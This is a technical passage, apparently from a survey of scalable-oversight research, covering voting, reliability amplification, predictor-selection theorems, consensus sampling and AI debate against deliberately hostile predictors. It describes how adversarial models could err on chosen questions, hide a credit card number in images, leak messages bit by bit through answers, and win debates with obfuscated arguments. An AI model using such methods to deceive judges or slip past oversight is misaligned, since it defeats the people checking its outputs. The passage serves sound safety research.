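Independent errors have one great advantage, which is that the clones can outvote them. Taylor suggests sampling several answers to the same question and taking a majority vote. If each of three answers to a yes-or-no question is wrong with probability ε, the majority is wrong when two or all three of them are wrong:

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³.

With votes of three, an error rate of 1% falls to about 0.03%. This still leaves a 26% chance that saboteurs win at least one vote in the tree of 1,000 clones. With votes of five, the chance is about 1%, the same as the original doubt about the human. Experimenters have also used voting to keep language models accurate over very long tasks.

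How much voting reduces errors depends on where the votes take place. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962) note that in a computer with triple redundancy, each of the three identical units may be a complete computer or as small as a single gate. Consider a tree of 100 steps, each with an error rate of 0.5%, in which any error makes the root answer wrong. The tree fails 39% of the time. Running it three times and voting only on the yes-or-no root answer reduces this to 34%. Voting at every step reduces it to 0.7% with the same number of answers, because the votes correct errors before they can combine. This assumes that the three voters at each step share the answers from the step below. If each voter asks for a separate set, the number of answers triples at every level and is 59,049 times as high after ten levels.

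John von Neumann studied this kind of repair in his 1952 lectures *Probabilistic Logics*, which dealt with how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. His problem was harder than the one above, because the part that counts the votes can also fail. Suppose that each input to a three-way vote is wrong with probability q, and that the gate reverses its result with probability ε. The output is wrong with probability

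ε + (1 − 2ε)(3q² − 2q³).

Voting helps only if this is less than q. For q below 1/2, that condition simplifies to

q(1 − q) > ε / (1 − 2ε).

The left side is less than 1/4 when q is less than 1/2, so the condition can hold only if ε/(1 − 2ε) is also less than 1/4, which means ε must be less than 1/6. With a noisier gate, the output of the vote is always less reliable than its inputs.

Even below the limit, voting can't remove every error, because the final answer can never be more reliable than the last gate. If the gates fail 10% of the time, a vote improves on inputs that are wrong between about 15% and 50% of the time, and repeated votes settle at an error rate of about 15%. If the gates fail 1% of the time, repeated votes settle at about 1.03%.

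Von Neumann proved that reliable computation is possible with three-input majority gates if they fail less than 0.73% of the time. His circuits alternate between levels that compute and levels that correct errors. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) reports that Hajek and Weller later found the exact limit for tree-shaped circuits, in which each gate's output goes to only one other gate. With three-input gates, these circuits can compute any yes-or-no function reliably if and only if the gates' failure rate is below 1/6. "Reliably" means that the output favors the correct answer by some fixed amount. Evans and Schulman extended the result to gates with any odd number of inputs. The limit rises to about 23% with five inputs and 27% with seven.

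The redundancy per part that von Neumann's repair requires grows slowly with the size of the machine. *Self-correcting two-dimensional arrays* (Gacs, 1989) states that replacing N perfect parts takes on the order of N log N unreliable ones. A machine with a million parts therefore needs only about twice as much redundancy per part as one with a thousand.

In a question tree, an ordinary program can count votes on numbers or yes-or-no answers with almost no errors, so the limit of 1/6 matters little. The voters only have to be right more than half the time. If the answers are in prose, a person or a predictor has to decide which ones agree, and the reliability of that judgement matters again.

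All of these results hold only if errors occur independently. If a predictor gives the wrong answer to some question 60% of the time, a majority vote among three samples is wrong 65% of the time. If it always gives the wrong answer to that question, no number of samples will help. Voting therefore works much less well against a hostile predictor that errs on chosen questions than against one that fails at random.

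### When the voters have to talk

Christiano uses *reliability amplification* to mean turning an agent that usually works into one that works much more reliably. In his model, the agent behaves well on every input with probability 1 − ε and acts as an adversary with probability ε. The model excludes questions that would make any copy of the agent fail, which he leaves to security amplification.

His method draws three copies of the agent. The copies talk, and then each proposes an action. Every copy votes for all the proposals it approves of, and the system picks at random from the proposals with the most votes. The chance that two or more copies are hostile is about 3ε², so the method mainly has to deal with the case where exactly one is, which happens about 3ε of the time. In that case, picking at random from all three proposals would select the hostile copy's proposal a third of the time,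 so the failure rate would still be about ε.

The well-behaved copies therefore have to be better than chance at recognizing good proposals. With ε = 1%, exactly one copy is hostile about 2.9% of the time. If the group then chooses the hostile proposal only one time in ten, and we count every case with two hostile copies as a failure, the overall failure rate is about 0.32%. Further rounds could reduce it.

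Christiano gives three reasons why this is harder than repairing a circuit.

- **There may be no single right answer.** Two working gates with the same inputs give the same output, but two sensible people may write different plans. Christiano imagines an agent that picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. Three copies will usually give three different answers, and if those with good answers cannot agree on one of them, the failure rate can never fall below 1%.
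- **The copies may have unequal abilities.** If the hostile copy is much more capable than the others, it may have far more influence on the discussion. Even if it can't get its own proposal accepted, it can tip the balance between the other two towards the one with a flaw too subtle for the others to notice. At least one copy is hostile about 3ε of the time, so adding copies gives such an adversary more chances to take part.
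- **Each copy has less time to think.** Redundant gates each do the same work as before. People who have to argue, criticize proposals and vote have less time left for the question itself, and Christiano was not sure that anything could make up for this.

Plans with several steps add a further difficulty. Suppose three people each propose a sensible first step, but each has a different idea of what should follow. Once the group chooses one person's step, only that person knows how to continue, and the others can't take over if that person fails. Christiano's solution requires the group to develop a shared plan that any of them could continue. The same problem arises in a question tree when someone asks a subquestion as part of a plan they haven't written down.

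Whether repair can keep up with growth depends on how quickly each changes the error rate. Suppose building a larger tree multiplies the error rate by ten, and a perfect three-way vote then turns the new rate q into about 3q². Together, they reduce the error rate only if it starts below about 0.33%. An initial rate of 1% rises to 10%, and the vote brings it back only to about 2.8%, but an initial rate of 0.1% rises to 1%, and the vote brings it down to 0.03%.

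If the vote comes before the growth, the limit is about 3%. For example, the vote reduces an error rate of 1% to 0.03%, and the growth then raises it to 0.3%.

People who agree imperfectly will do worse than a perfect vote. Christiano expected each round of repair to divide the error rate by some factor R and cost an amount of ability Δ, while each round of growth multiplies the error rate by R′ and adds an amount of ability Δ′. The combination makes progress if

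Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

If growth multiplies errors by ten and repair divides them by three, each round of growth needs about 2.1 rounds of repair to bring errors back down. Ability then rises overall only if a round of growth adds more than 2.1 times the ability that a round of repair removes. Christiano thought the condition was quite plausible but "definitely not a sure thing". He wrote that if repair works poorly, cascading failures could be fatal to attempts to build a powerful, trustworthy agent out of weaker ones.

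## Mathematical results on learning which predictor to trust

Voting does not correct a predictor that always gives the same wrong answer to a chosen question. The system needs the human's own answers to catch such a predictor, and the human has time to give very few. Several theorems give upper bounds on how many answers are needed, though each rests on assumptions that an adversarial predictor might violate.

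### A million bad days or a thousand

In Christiano's open problem, a system answers N = 100,000 questions a day, the human answers one of them, and the predictor loses at most R = 10 bits more than a good-enough one. If the system picks the human's question at random, there can be N × R = 1,000,000 bad days, or about 2,700 years. This is because the human has one chance in 100,000 each day of answering a question that the predictor gets wrong, and the predictor may have to lose all ten bits, one at a time, before it becomes good enough.

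Christiano doubted that any strategy could guarantee fewer than about 1,000 bad days, the smaller of 2^R and N. He did not prove this, but a simple case shows why it is plausible. Suppose the same questions come up every day, and the human gives an ordinary answer to all but one. The good-enough predictor correctly identifies the exception. The actual predictor gives each of 1,024 questions an equal chance of being the exception, so it predicts an ordinary answer to each of them and gets one wrong every day. Each ordinary answer from the human rules out one candidate, so the search can take 1,023 days. By the end, the predictor has lost exactly ten bits, the most the problem allows.

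A limit of about 1,000 is possible if the system has an explicit list of predictors. Suppose the list has 1,000 predictors, each gives a definite answer to every question, and one is always right. The system outputs the most popular answer to each question. It then asks the human the question on which the most predictors reject the popular answer.

On a bad day, the popular answer to some question is wrong. The good predictor disagrees with it, so at least one predictor must also disagree with the popular answer to the most contested question. If the human gives the popular answer to that question, the system drops the predictors that disagreed with it. Otherwise, it drops the predictors that gave it. Either way, it drops at least one predictor, and it never drops the good one, so there are at most 999 bad days. The same argument works for a weighted list if good predictors hold at least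 1/1,000 of the weight.

The limit is often higher than the number of human answers needed. If every contested question split the surviving predictors in half, ten answers would be enough. But hostile predictors can each err on a different question, so that each answer exposes only one of them.

None of this works for an opaque predictor, because there are no dissenters to count. Christiano considered asking the predictor to name a question that it will answer badly. If it is right, training on the human's answer makes rapid progress. If it is wrong, it can learn from that mistake about itself, but perhaps exponentially more slowly. With a ten-bit allowance, it can give the right question as little as 1/1,024 of the probability that a good-enough predictor would, which is where 2^R comes from.

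This approach has to tell useful mistakes from unpredictable questions, which is difficult. It also needs a predictor that can predict itself, which Solomonoff induction generally cannot do. Christiano suggested replacing Solomonoff induction with a "reflective oracle machine", an idealised predictor that can reason about worlds containing machines like itself.

### The price of knowing when to ask

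Li, Littman and Walsh introduced KWIK learning for cases where a wrong prediction is much worse than no prediction. The questions can come in any order, even one an adversary chooses. For each question, the learner must output either a prediction within ε of a good one or "I don't know". It may output "I don't know" only a limited number of times, and each time it then receives the correct answer.

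*Reliable prediction* illustrates this with 100 experts who give probabilities for the human's answers. The learner follows Taylor's rule of asking the human only when experts with good records disagree, which here means that their probabilities differ by more than ε. In *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, Taylor hoped to prove that n predictors would need not much more than n questions. This is easy to prove when the predictors give definite answers, because at least one of them is wrong whenever they disagree.

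Learning to predict probabilities takes more answers, because a small error takes many answers to detect. With K experts, the learner needs about K/ε² answers, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 100 experts and an accuracy of 1%, that is a million answers. Taylor's version guarantees that, with high probability, every prediction it outputs is within ε of the correct expert's. She would then search for questions that the learner still cannot answer, ask the human those questions until none are left, and freeze the result as a fixed predictor.

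The proof assumes that the human's answers follow one expert's probabilities. Taylor came to doubt this assumption for predictors with limited computing power. Suppose an honest expert assigns a probability of 80% to the correct answer to each of 30 arithmetic questions, while a hostile expert that has focused its effort on arithmetic assigns 99%. After the 30 questions, the evidence favors the hostile expert by nearly 600 to 1, and the learner may discard the honest expert before the hostile one makes its first deliberate error.

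She was also worried about the number of answers needed, which grows in proportion to K. A class containing every program 100 bits long has more than 10^30 members. *Reliable prediction* notes that it is hard to prove KWIK guarantees for anything more complicated than a small set of experts or a class of linear predictors.

### Using the lowest probability

Christiano's rule against overestimating takes the lowest probability that any credible predictor gives each answer, then scales these minimums up so that they sum to 1. If the good predictor is among the credible ones, no minimum exceeds the good predictor's probability for that answer. Scaling multiplies each minimum by 1/S, where S is their original sum, so no answer gets more than 1/S times its probability under the good predictor. In the earlier example, predictors A and B had minimums of 60% for yes, 20% for no and 0% for a harmful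 answer, so S is 0.8 and the factor is 1.25. To keep the factor at or below 1 + ε, the system has to ask the human whenever S falls below 1/(1 + ε).

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, leave the minimums as they are. Their system would answer yes with probability 60%, answer no with probability 20%, and ask the human with the remaining 20%. They wanted a guarantee for a system whose world never restarts. Earlier theory assumed repeated fresh starts, as when a driving program gets a new car after each crash.

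The system begins with a list of hypotheses about the human, each with some initial weight, and updates the weights as the human answers. It ranks the hypotheses by current weight and takes a hypothesis seriously if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. A smaller α makes the system more cautious. If the correct hypothesis starts with weight w, the main results are as follows:

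- The correct hypothesis stays in the serious group forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. Setting α to w/100 makes this 99%.
- Let θₜ be the chance of asking the human at step t. The expected sum of θₜ³ over all time is at most |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12), where |A| is the number of possible answers. The system therefore asks less and less often, though it may never stop.
- As long as the correct hypothesis stays in the group, the system's predictions converge to the human's probabilities. If the world also responds in the same way to an answer whoever gives it, events that would be extremely unlikely with the human in charge remain unlikely with the system in charge.

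The numbers in these guarantees are enormous. With two possible answers, w = 1/1,000 and α = w/100, the limit on the sum is about 5 × 10^19. Over 1,000 steps, the theorem about unlikely events gives a useful bound only if the human's own chance of causing the event is below one in a number with more than 100 million digits.

In the paper's one test, the method did far better than the theorem's limit. An imitator learned to recommend restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million hypotheses about the human agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it consulted the human about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4% of the clients' requests, and no client left. If the hypotheses began with equal weight, the theorem's limit for this case would be about 2 × 10^50. But the imitator's hypotheses included the correct one, and none of the others had been designed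 to err at a damaging moment.

Cohen and colleagues say the main weaknesses include the need for a correct hypothesis and the difficulty of choosing α without knowing w. Any computer model of a person will be wrong somewhere, so the assumption that a hypothesis is correct is as doubtful here as it was for Taylor's experts.

### One hypothesis against all the rest

In a comment on Michael Cohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), a forum post announcing the result, Christiano described a case with N hypotheses, one of them correct, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. On one decision, all the wrong hypotheses recommend the same disastrous action. On each of the others, a different wrong hypothesis predicts that the correct action would be disastrous, and the rest recommend that action. On every decision, then, one hypothesis disagrees with all the others.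 This pattern doesn't show whether the lone hypothesis is right, so the system has to query the human every time.

If the hypotheses start with equal weight, the number of questions is 1/w. Christiano thought w could be below 2^(−10^14) for a realistic model of a person, and he would have preferred the number of questions to grow only with the logarithm of 1/w. Cohen agreed that no guarantee could beat 1/w in this case. His own guarantee was worse, with a bound that grows with the fourth power of 1/w when α is set in proportion to w.

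But Cohen thought the case was absurdly unlikely. If the system first observes a paragraph of text, at least half of the wrong hypotheses will probably have predicted something else. As long as each observation removes a constant fraction of them, the number of questions grows only logarithmically. Eventually all the surviving hypotheses can predict well, but some will do so only until a wrong prediction could cause harm. The number of further questions then depends on how much weight these harmful hypotheses have compared with the correct one.

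Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, turned this idea into a short algorithm in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Suppose the human answers every question with a definite yes or no, the correct hypothesis has initial weight at least g, and the hostile hypotheses together have weight at most m. The system answers yes if the surviving hypotheses that predict yes outweigh those that predict no by more than m, or if none predict no. It answers no under the matching conditions, and otherwise asks the human. If yes leads by more than m, it would still lead without the hostile hypotheses.

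The number of questions is on the order of log(1/m) + m/g. While the surviving weight is far above m, the system asks only when the two sides are nearly equal in weight, so each answer removes about half of it. After that, each answer removes at least one hypothesis of weight g or more, and only about m/g of those can remain. With m = 1/100 and g = 1/10,000, the two terms are about 7 and 100, while 1/g questions would be 10,000.

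Christiano accepted that this settled the question for deterministic human answers, and expected an overhead of about (m/g)² when the answers are random. He was less sure that m/g would be small. Describing the right model of a person might take a trillion bits, and he would not be surprised if an effective hostile model could be described in 100 fewer bits, which would give it 2^100 times the weight of the right one.

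Cohen expected the honest model to be shorter than a hostile one, because a hostile model has to work out the correct answer and also decide when to depart from it, so removing the second part should leave something simpler. Christiano replied that part of a program can take more bits to specify than the whole. For example, a short program might search for another program and run it, and that second program could be very long. Nobody in the exchange could estimate the ratio of the two models' lengths from evidence.

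These methods compare many hypotheses, but ordinary training produces only one neural network. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points. Evan Hubinger replied that networks from the same training process tend to behave very similarly. If the networks share an error, they will not disagree about it, so the system will not issue a query.

### Questions that resemble earlier ones

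Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner that doesn't use weights on hypotheses about the human. It faces T situations in sequence, and in each one it either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, but the learner never observes that chance. Multiplying these chances gives the probability of getting through all T situations safely. The goal is to come as close as possible to the mentor's probability while asking in a fraction of situations that shrinks as T grows.

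To learn about a situation without asking the mentor, the learner has to rely on similar situations. The paper assumes that if the learner takes the mentor's action for situation x′ in situation x, rather than the mentor's action for x, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

Even with this assumption, the general result is negative. In the worst case, any learner that asks the mentor in a shrinking fraction of situations becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as T grows, although the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own correct action that reveals nothing about the others. For example, if a million situations are spread evenly over 10,000 sections, with L = 1, and the learner asks the mentor 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections get no question and the learner can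 only guess there. Each wrong guess adds at most 0.00005 to the risk, but hundreds of thousands of them reduce the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe to about one in 77,000.

The positive result requires the mentor to follow a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of situations for which every possible pattern of actions matches some rule in the class. For rules with a single cut-off, such as "brake if the distance is below x", it is 1. The learner keeps a weighted list of rules and updates the weights by asking the mentor at random times, which keeps mistakes rare. It also asks whenever it has not seen the mentor take the action it is about to take in a similar enough situation, which limits the harm from each mistake.

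If n numbers describe each situation, then over T situations the gap between learner and mentor shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million situations give 100,000 questions for n = 1 and about 720,000 for n = 10. For n = 10, halving the gap takes about two million times as many situations. A useful description of a written question would probably need far more than ten numbers.

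Adversarial predictors make two of the assumptions harder to satisfy. The result for a finite VC dimension requires situations to arrive with some randomness. If an adversary can pick them exactly, the theorem needs a stricter measure of simplicity, and even the cut-off rules are not simple by that measure. The similarity assumption is also harder to meet, because adding the word "not" to a question hardly changes its text but may reverse the correct answer. The assumption can hold only if questions are described in a way that places those two far apart. Plaut and colleagues also prove that some such assumption is necessary, because if any departure from the mentor is catastrophic, no learner can succeed while asking the mentor in a shrinking fraction of situations.

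In their setting, the learner only has to avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) covers the harder case in which the learner must also earn a high reward.

### Abstaining when the models do not overlap

A system can also use the minimums without asking anybody. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine k models, of which at least s are safe, without knowing which ones. The algorithm picks a model at random and draws an answer from it. It then looks up the probability that every model gives this answer, and accepts the answer with probability

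(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).

If it rejects the answer, it tries again, and after R failed rounds it abstains. (R now stands for rounds, not bits.)

With k = 2 and s = 1, this comes very close to Christiano's rule. For predictors A and B, each round outputs yes with probability 60%, no with probability 20% and the harmful answer never, and fails 20% of the time. After three rounds, the chance of abstaining is 0.8%. When the algorithm answers, it says yes 75% of the time and no 25%, the same probabilities as scaling up the minimums to sum to 100%. Kalai and colleagues prove that no method that always answers can match this guarantee against every possible set of harmful answers.

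With R rounds, the chance of an unsafe answer is guaranteed to be at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. This guarantee doesn't require defining "unsafe" in advance, and it holds however adversarial the other models are. But when s = 1, a single adversarial model can force abstention by assigning zero probability to every answer the safe model might output.

To limit abstention, the method needs a majority of the models to be safe and to often assign similar probabilities to the same answers. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 20%, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9^R. Guaranteeing a chance below 1% takes 44 rounds, so the method's risk can be up to 44 times that of the safe models. For long texts, the overlap between two good models may be exponentially small. It is much larger for yes-or-no answers, so the method is better suited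 to a question tree with short answers than to one in which people exchange essays.

In a small experiment with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. The algorithm never returned one of these pictures, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to 0% with four rounds. These pictures were easy to reject, because the source gave its own picture a probability of 100% and the other two sources would almost never have produced it.

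A later variant in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) abstains less often. It stores the answers it rejects, and if every round fails, it flips a coin to either abstain or return one of the stored answers that came closest to acceptance. For predictors A and B with three rounds, this halves the abstention rate to 0.4%. It also returns the harmful answer about once in 2,000 runs, when all three draws produce it.

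### From one question to a whole tree

All of these theorems were proved for a single question or a sequence of questions, not for a tree. One way to apply them to a tree is to treat its nodes as a long sequence, but most of the guarantees then require very large resources.

Elimination is the method least affected by the size of the tree. Its recursive search does not have to find the most contested question by comparing predictors on all 10^30 questions in Christiano's tree, which would be infeasible. It needs at most n − 1 searches however large the tree is, provided that one predictor is right throughout.

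In KWIK learning, small errors at separate nodes can add up. To keep the total error over 1,000 nodes below 1%, each prediction has to be within 0.00001 of the correct one, which would take about 20 billion human answers even with only two experts. The guarantee would still apply only to a tree that samples each answer separately, because it doesn't cover correlations between answers.

Christiano raised a similar problem with the method of Cohen and colleagues. If each node can multiply the chance of disaster by up to 1 + ε, a tree of N nodes needs ε to be about 1/N, which keeps the total factor below 2.72. He thought the number of human answers would have to grow at least as fast as 1/ε, and so at least as fast as the tree. A predictor might avoid this by learning from what the human would have said elsewhere in the tree, but he had not worked out how.

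Plaut and colleagues prove a rate slightly better than one human answer per node. If one number describes each question, 10^30 nodes would need on the order of 10^25 human answers.

Consensus sampling needs a human answer only when it abstains. With predictors A and B and three rounds per question, it would abstain at about eight nodes in a tree of 1,000, which a person could handle. Kalai and colleagues warn that their limits apply to each prompt separately and that risk builds up over repeated calls. If the safe model errs once in a million questions, the chance of an unsafe answer anywhere in the tree is at most 0.3%. A hostile model can also influence each answer by up to log₂(R + 1) bits, where R is the number of rounds. With three rounds, that is two bits per answer and up to 2,000 bits over the whole tree, enough to encode a message of about 250 characters.

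## Debate as a search for disagreement, and arguments with no findable flaw

The recursive search follows a fixed procedure and compares two predictors' answers at every node it visits. In AI debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, one AI system defends an answer while an opponent chooses which part of the defence to examine. The human judges only the last claim they reach.

### One path through the argument

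In the simplest version of debate, two agents each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent said the most true and useful things, and that agent wins while the other loses.

Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent doubts that another statement would change the judge's mind, not as soon as the judge feels sure. Otherwise, a judge who had never heard of expedited passports would have settled on Alaska before Bob replied. Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, since that would concede that Bali beats Alaska.

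The full case for an answer is a tree of every point and counterpoint, too large for anyone to read. A debate follows one path through it. If both agents choose their moves well, the result is evidence about the whole tree, just as one game of Go between two professionals shows an amateur which of them is probably stronger.

Irving and colleagues also apply debate to counting primes. Suppose Alice makes the same mistake as predictor B in the recursive search, counting four primes from 20 to 23 instead of one, so she claims there are 14 primes below 32. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob points to the half with the wrong count. Alice then divides that count in the same way. After five such choices, Alice is defending the claim that 20 is prime, and the judge checks that one number. For 100-bit primes, Bob would make 100 choices. He has to know which half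 is wrong each time, but he doesn't have to give his own count.

Debate therefore depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, a question Irving and colleagues leave to experiment. In their one test, the judge was a program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Letting two agents argue by revealing pixels raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. This was a favorable case for debate because neither agent could lie about a pixel.

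### What the judge no longer has to find

The people in HCH have to think of every subquestion themselves, and they may all miss a good way to split a question. In debate, the agents propose the splits, and the judge only has to follow them. For example, if the question is whether a large number has a factor, an agent that knows one can state it, and the judge can check it with a single division. The people in HCH would have to search for a factor through one range of numbers after another.

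Complexity theory gives an idealised measure of this help. Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a polynomial-time program H, much as Hubinger did with the human in HCH. If one agent may supply a statement x, H can settle any question whose solutions are easy to check. If a second agent may reply with y, the answer is yes when some x makes H accept no matter what y is. When the agents alternate for a polynomial number of turns, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE. This result assumes the agents have unlimited computing power and so can find any flaw.

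Help from debaters carries a risk of manipulation, because they write nearly everything the judge reads. Taylor's scheme for mixed predictors, by contrast, kept the predictors from writing the questions that a human reads. In debate, the main protection against a manipulative statement is that the opponent can warn the judge about it.

### A flaw that neither side can locate

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics problems. They chose judges who passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debated problems would be too hard for them to solve alone.

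Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. Some debaters avoided precise answers, so the new rules made each side state explicit claims, one of which the next round would examine. Others made vague statements and decided later what they had meant. To prevent this, the researchers introduced *cross-examination*, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater who doesn't know what has happened since the statement. Since a person can't be copied, a teammate who had read only that far answered instead. With unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions an exponentially long computation can check. This class includes every problem that weak HCH can solve.

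One dishonest strategy still worked after all these changes. A debater could build a long argument that contained an error without either side knowing where it was. This is called the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

A simple example uses RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit cryptography challenge number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She picks a number X below its square root and claims that there is no prime factor up to X and none between X and the square root. Exactly one of these claims is false, but Bob can't tell which, so he has to guess. Alice then splits the range he picks in the same way. After ten rounds, Bob is disputing one of 1,024 possible ranges, and 1,023 of them contain no prime factor. Although he knows that Alice is wrong, he almost certainly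 ends up disputing a true claim.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular trick would work. Bob could explain that factors are hard to find, so his failure to name one shows little. But they also give a construction in formal logic that works for any false statement. A version of it goes as follows. To defend a statement S, Alice picks some other statement B that seems equally likely to be true or false, and claims:

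1. B implies S.
2. If claim 1 is true, then S is true.

If S is true, both claims are true. If S is false, exactly one of them is false, which is claim 1 if B is true and claim 2 if B is false. Alice defends each claim in the same way with a new B. Ten rounds produce 1,024 claims. If S is false, exactly one of these is false, and Bob can't find it without knowing which of Alice's chosen statements are true.

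The debater repeatedly picks a relevant subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this strategy worked for every physics question they had been studying.

An honest debater can end up in the same position as a dishonest one, because correct arguments are often long too, and one error can ruin them. Suppose Alice has given a correct argument and a dishonest Bob replies that it contains a mistake he can't locate. The judge hears exactly what an honest Bob would say about an obfuscated argument. Checking a random step hardly helps, because almost every step in an obfuscated argument is also correct. In two partly written honest arguments, each with about 30 claims so far, the largest disagreement about any single claim at the end of a branch was between probabilities of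 roughly 100% and 96%. To favor the honest side, the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim.

An honest expert might sense from years of solving similar problems that an argument is suspicious, but may have no way to convey this to the judge. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only when random checking would find any flaw in it, either because the argument is short or because it would take many errors to make it fail. For debaters with limited computing power, this reduces the problems debate can solve from NEXP to roughly those whose complete arguments the debaters can write out.

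Question trees have the same weakness. A reply under the post describes their version of it as splitting a question into subquestions, some of which the model can't answer. The recursive search avoids this only by assuming that one predictor is right at every node. A predictor that knows RSA-2048 is not prime but doesn't know where its factors are would violate that assumption.

### Writing out every step

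One formal answer is to give up recursion. In the protocol from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), Alice writes out her whole argument, Bob names a step he says is wrong, and the human checks only that step. Each step is simple enough for a human to judge, and the debaters can predict those judgements, so Bob can find an error by going through the steps. The method resembles refereed delegation, with human judgement as one of the operations.

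The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the debaters and the judge. For an argument of T steps, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T units of computation to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T.

These results assume that the human always gives the same answer to the same question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover less predictable judges. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice might exclude a study and predict a 75% chance that a human would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes this, several people judge the study, and Alice wins if close to 75% of them find a clear flaw.

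Small errors in such probabilities can add up over a long argument, so the theorem requires that changing each human probability by at most ε changes the probability of the final answer by at most Kε. The number of human judgements grows with K². With the constants in the published protocol, a single dispute takes about 20 million judgements even when K = 1, though a computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

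The greater limitation is that somebody has to write the whole argument. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the version of an argument that a human can judge may be far too long for an AI to write, even if the version that another AI can judge is short. Debaters would then want to expand only part of the argument, as in recursive debate, which would bring back the obfuscated arguments problem.

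### Putting probabilities on the subclaims

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the recursion but change what Bob has to do. He no longer has to find the flaw. He estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice has to find an estimate that is wrong. Alice is the *prover* and Bob the *estimator*. They proceed as follows:

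1. Alice answers the root question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw turns his probability into a yes or a no, and Alice gets a small reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice states whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
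4. A random draw from these probabilities picks one combination, and a fixed rule works out whether the current claim would then be true (1) or false (0). If Alice said "too low", she receives this result minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she receives the opposite amount, and if she said "about right", she receives nothing.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the process repeats from step 2.
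6. At the lowest level, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the stakes rise with every round. Suppose Bob gives a claim a probability of 90%, but his probabilities for the subclaims imply only 60%. If Alice said that 90% was too high, she gains an average of 0.3 times that round's stakes.

Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each contains no factor. Bob has run the quick test, so he gives her answer a probability of zero. He says that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim therefore has a 90% chance of being true, which is consistent with his zero for the whole. Alice picks a range and says that 90% is too low. If the truth about that range were revealed now, she would gain 0.1 nine times in ten and lose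 0.9 once in ten, for an average of zero. She can expect to profit only if she knows something about where the factor is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works in general. For any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who needs only moderately more computation than she does and whose probabilities she can hardly distinguish from the truth. Against this Bob, her average reward depends almost entirely on how often her root answers are correct. The proof constructs him by correcting his probabilities whenever Alice could exploit them. Nobody can carry out this construction, because every correction requires the true answers, so training would have to find such a Bob.

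The other half of the result protects an honest Alice. If she can correctly answer every subclaim, and her argument meets a condition called *stability*, no Bob can push her expected reward below a fixed level. Suppose these conditions nearly always hold, Alice's strategy is close to optimal, and Bob responds well to it. Then she answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, where ε measures how far the situation departs from the ideal.

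This is an average, so it offers little protection against a predictor that errs on one question in 100,000. Ruling out that error rate requires an ε of about two in a million. The proven limit on Bob's computation grows with 1/ε² and would be extremely large at that value.

### Which arguments are stable enough

Suppose each subclaim has probability at most ε of being answered wrongly, and the errors may depend on each other in any way. An argument is ρ-stable if, at every level, the claim that rests on those subclaims is then wrong with probability at most ρε. A small ρ means the argument tolerates mistakes.

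Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favorable study has a 25% chance of being wrong and the majority is certain to flip, so ρ is 4.

An argument that needs every subclaim to be true has the worst possible ρ, which is q. If exactly one of ten subclaims is always false, and each is equally likely to be that one, then each has only a 10% chance of being false but the conclusion is always false. Mathematical proofs have this form, and so does the prime tree, where a total is certain to be right only if both halves are.

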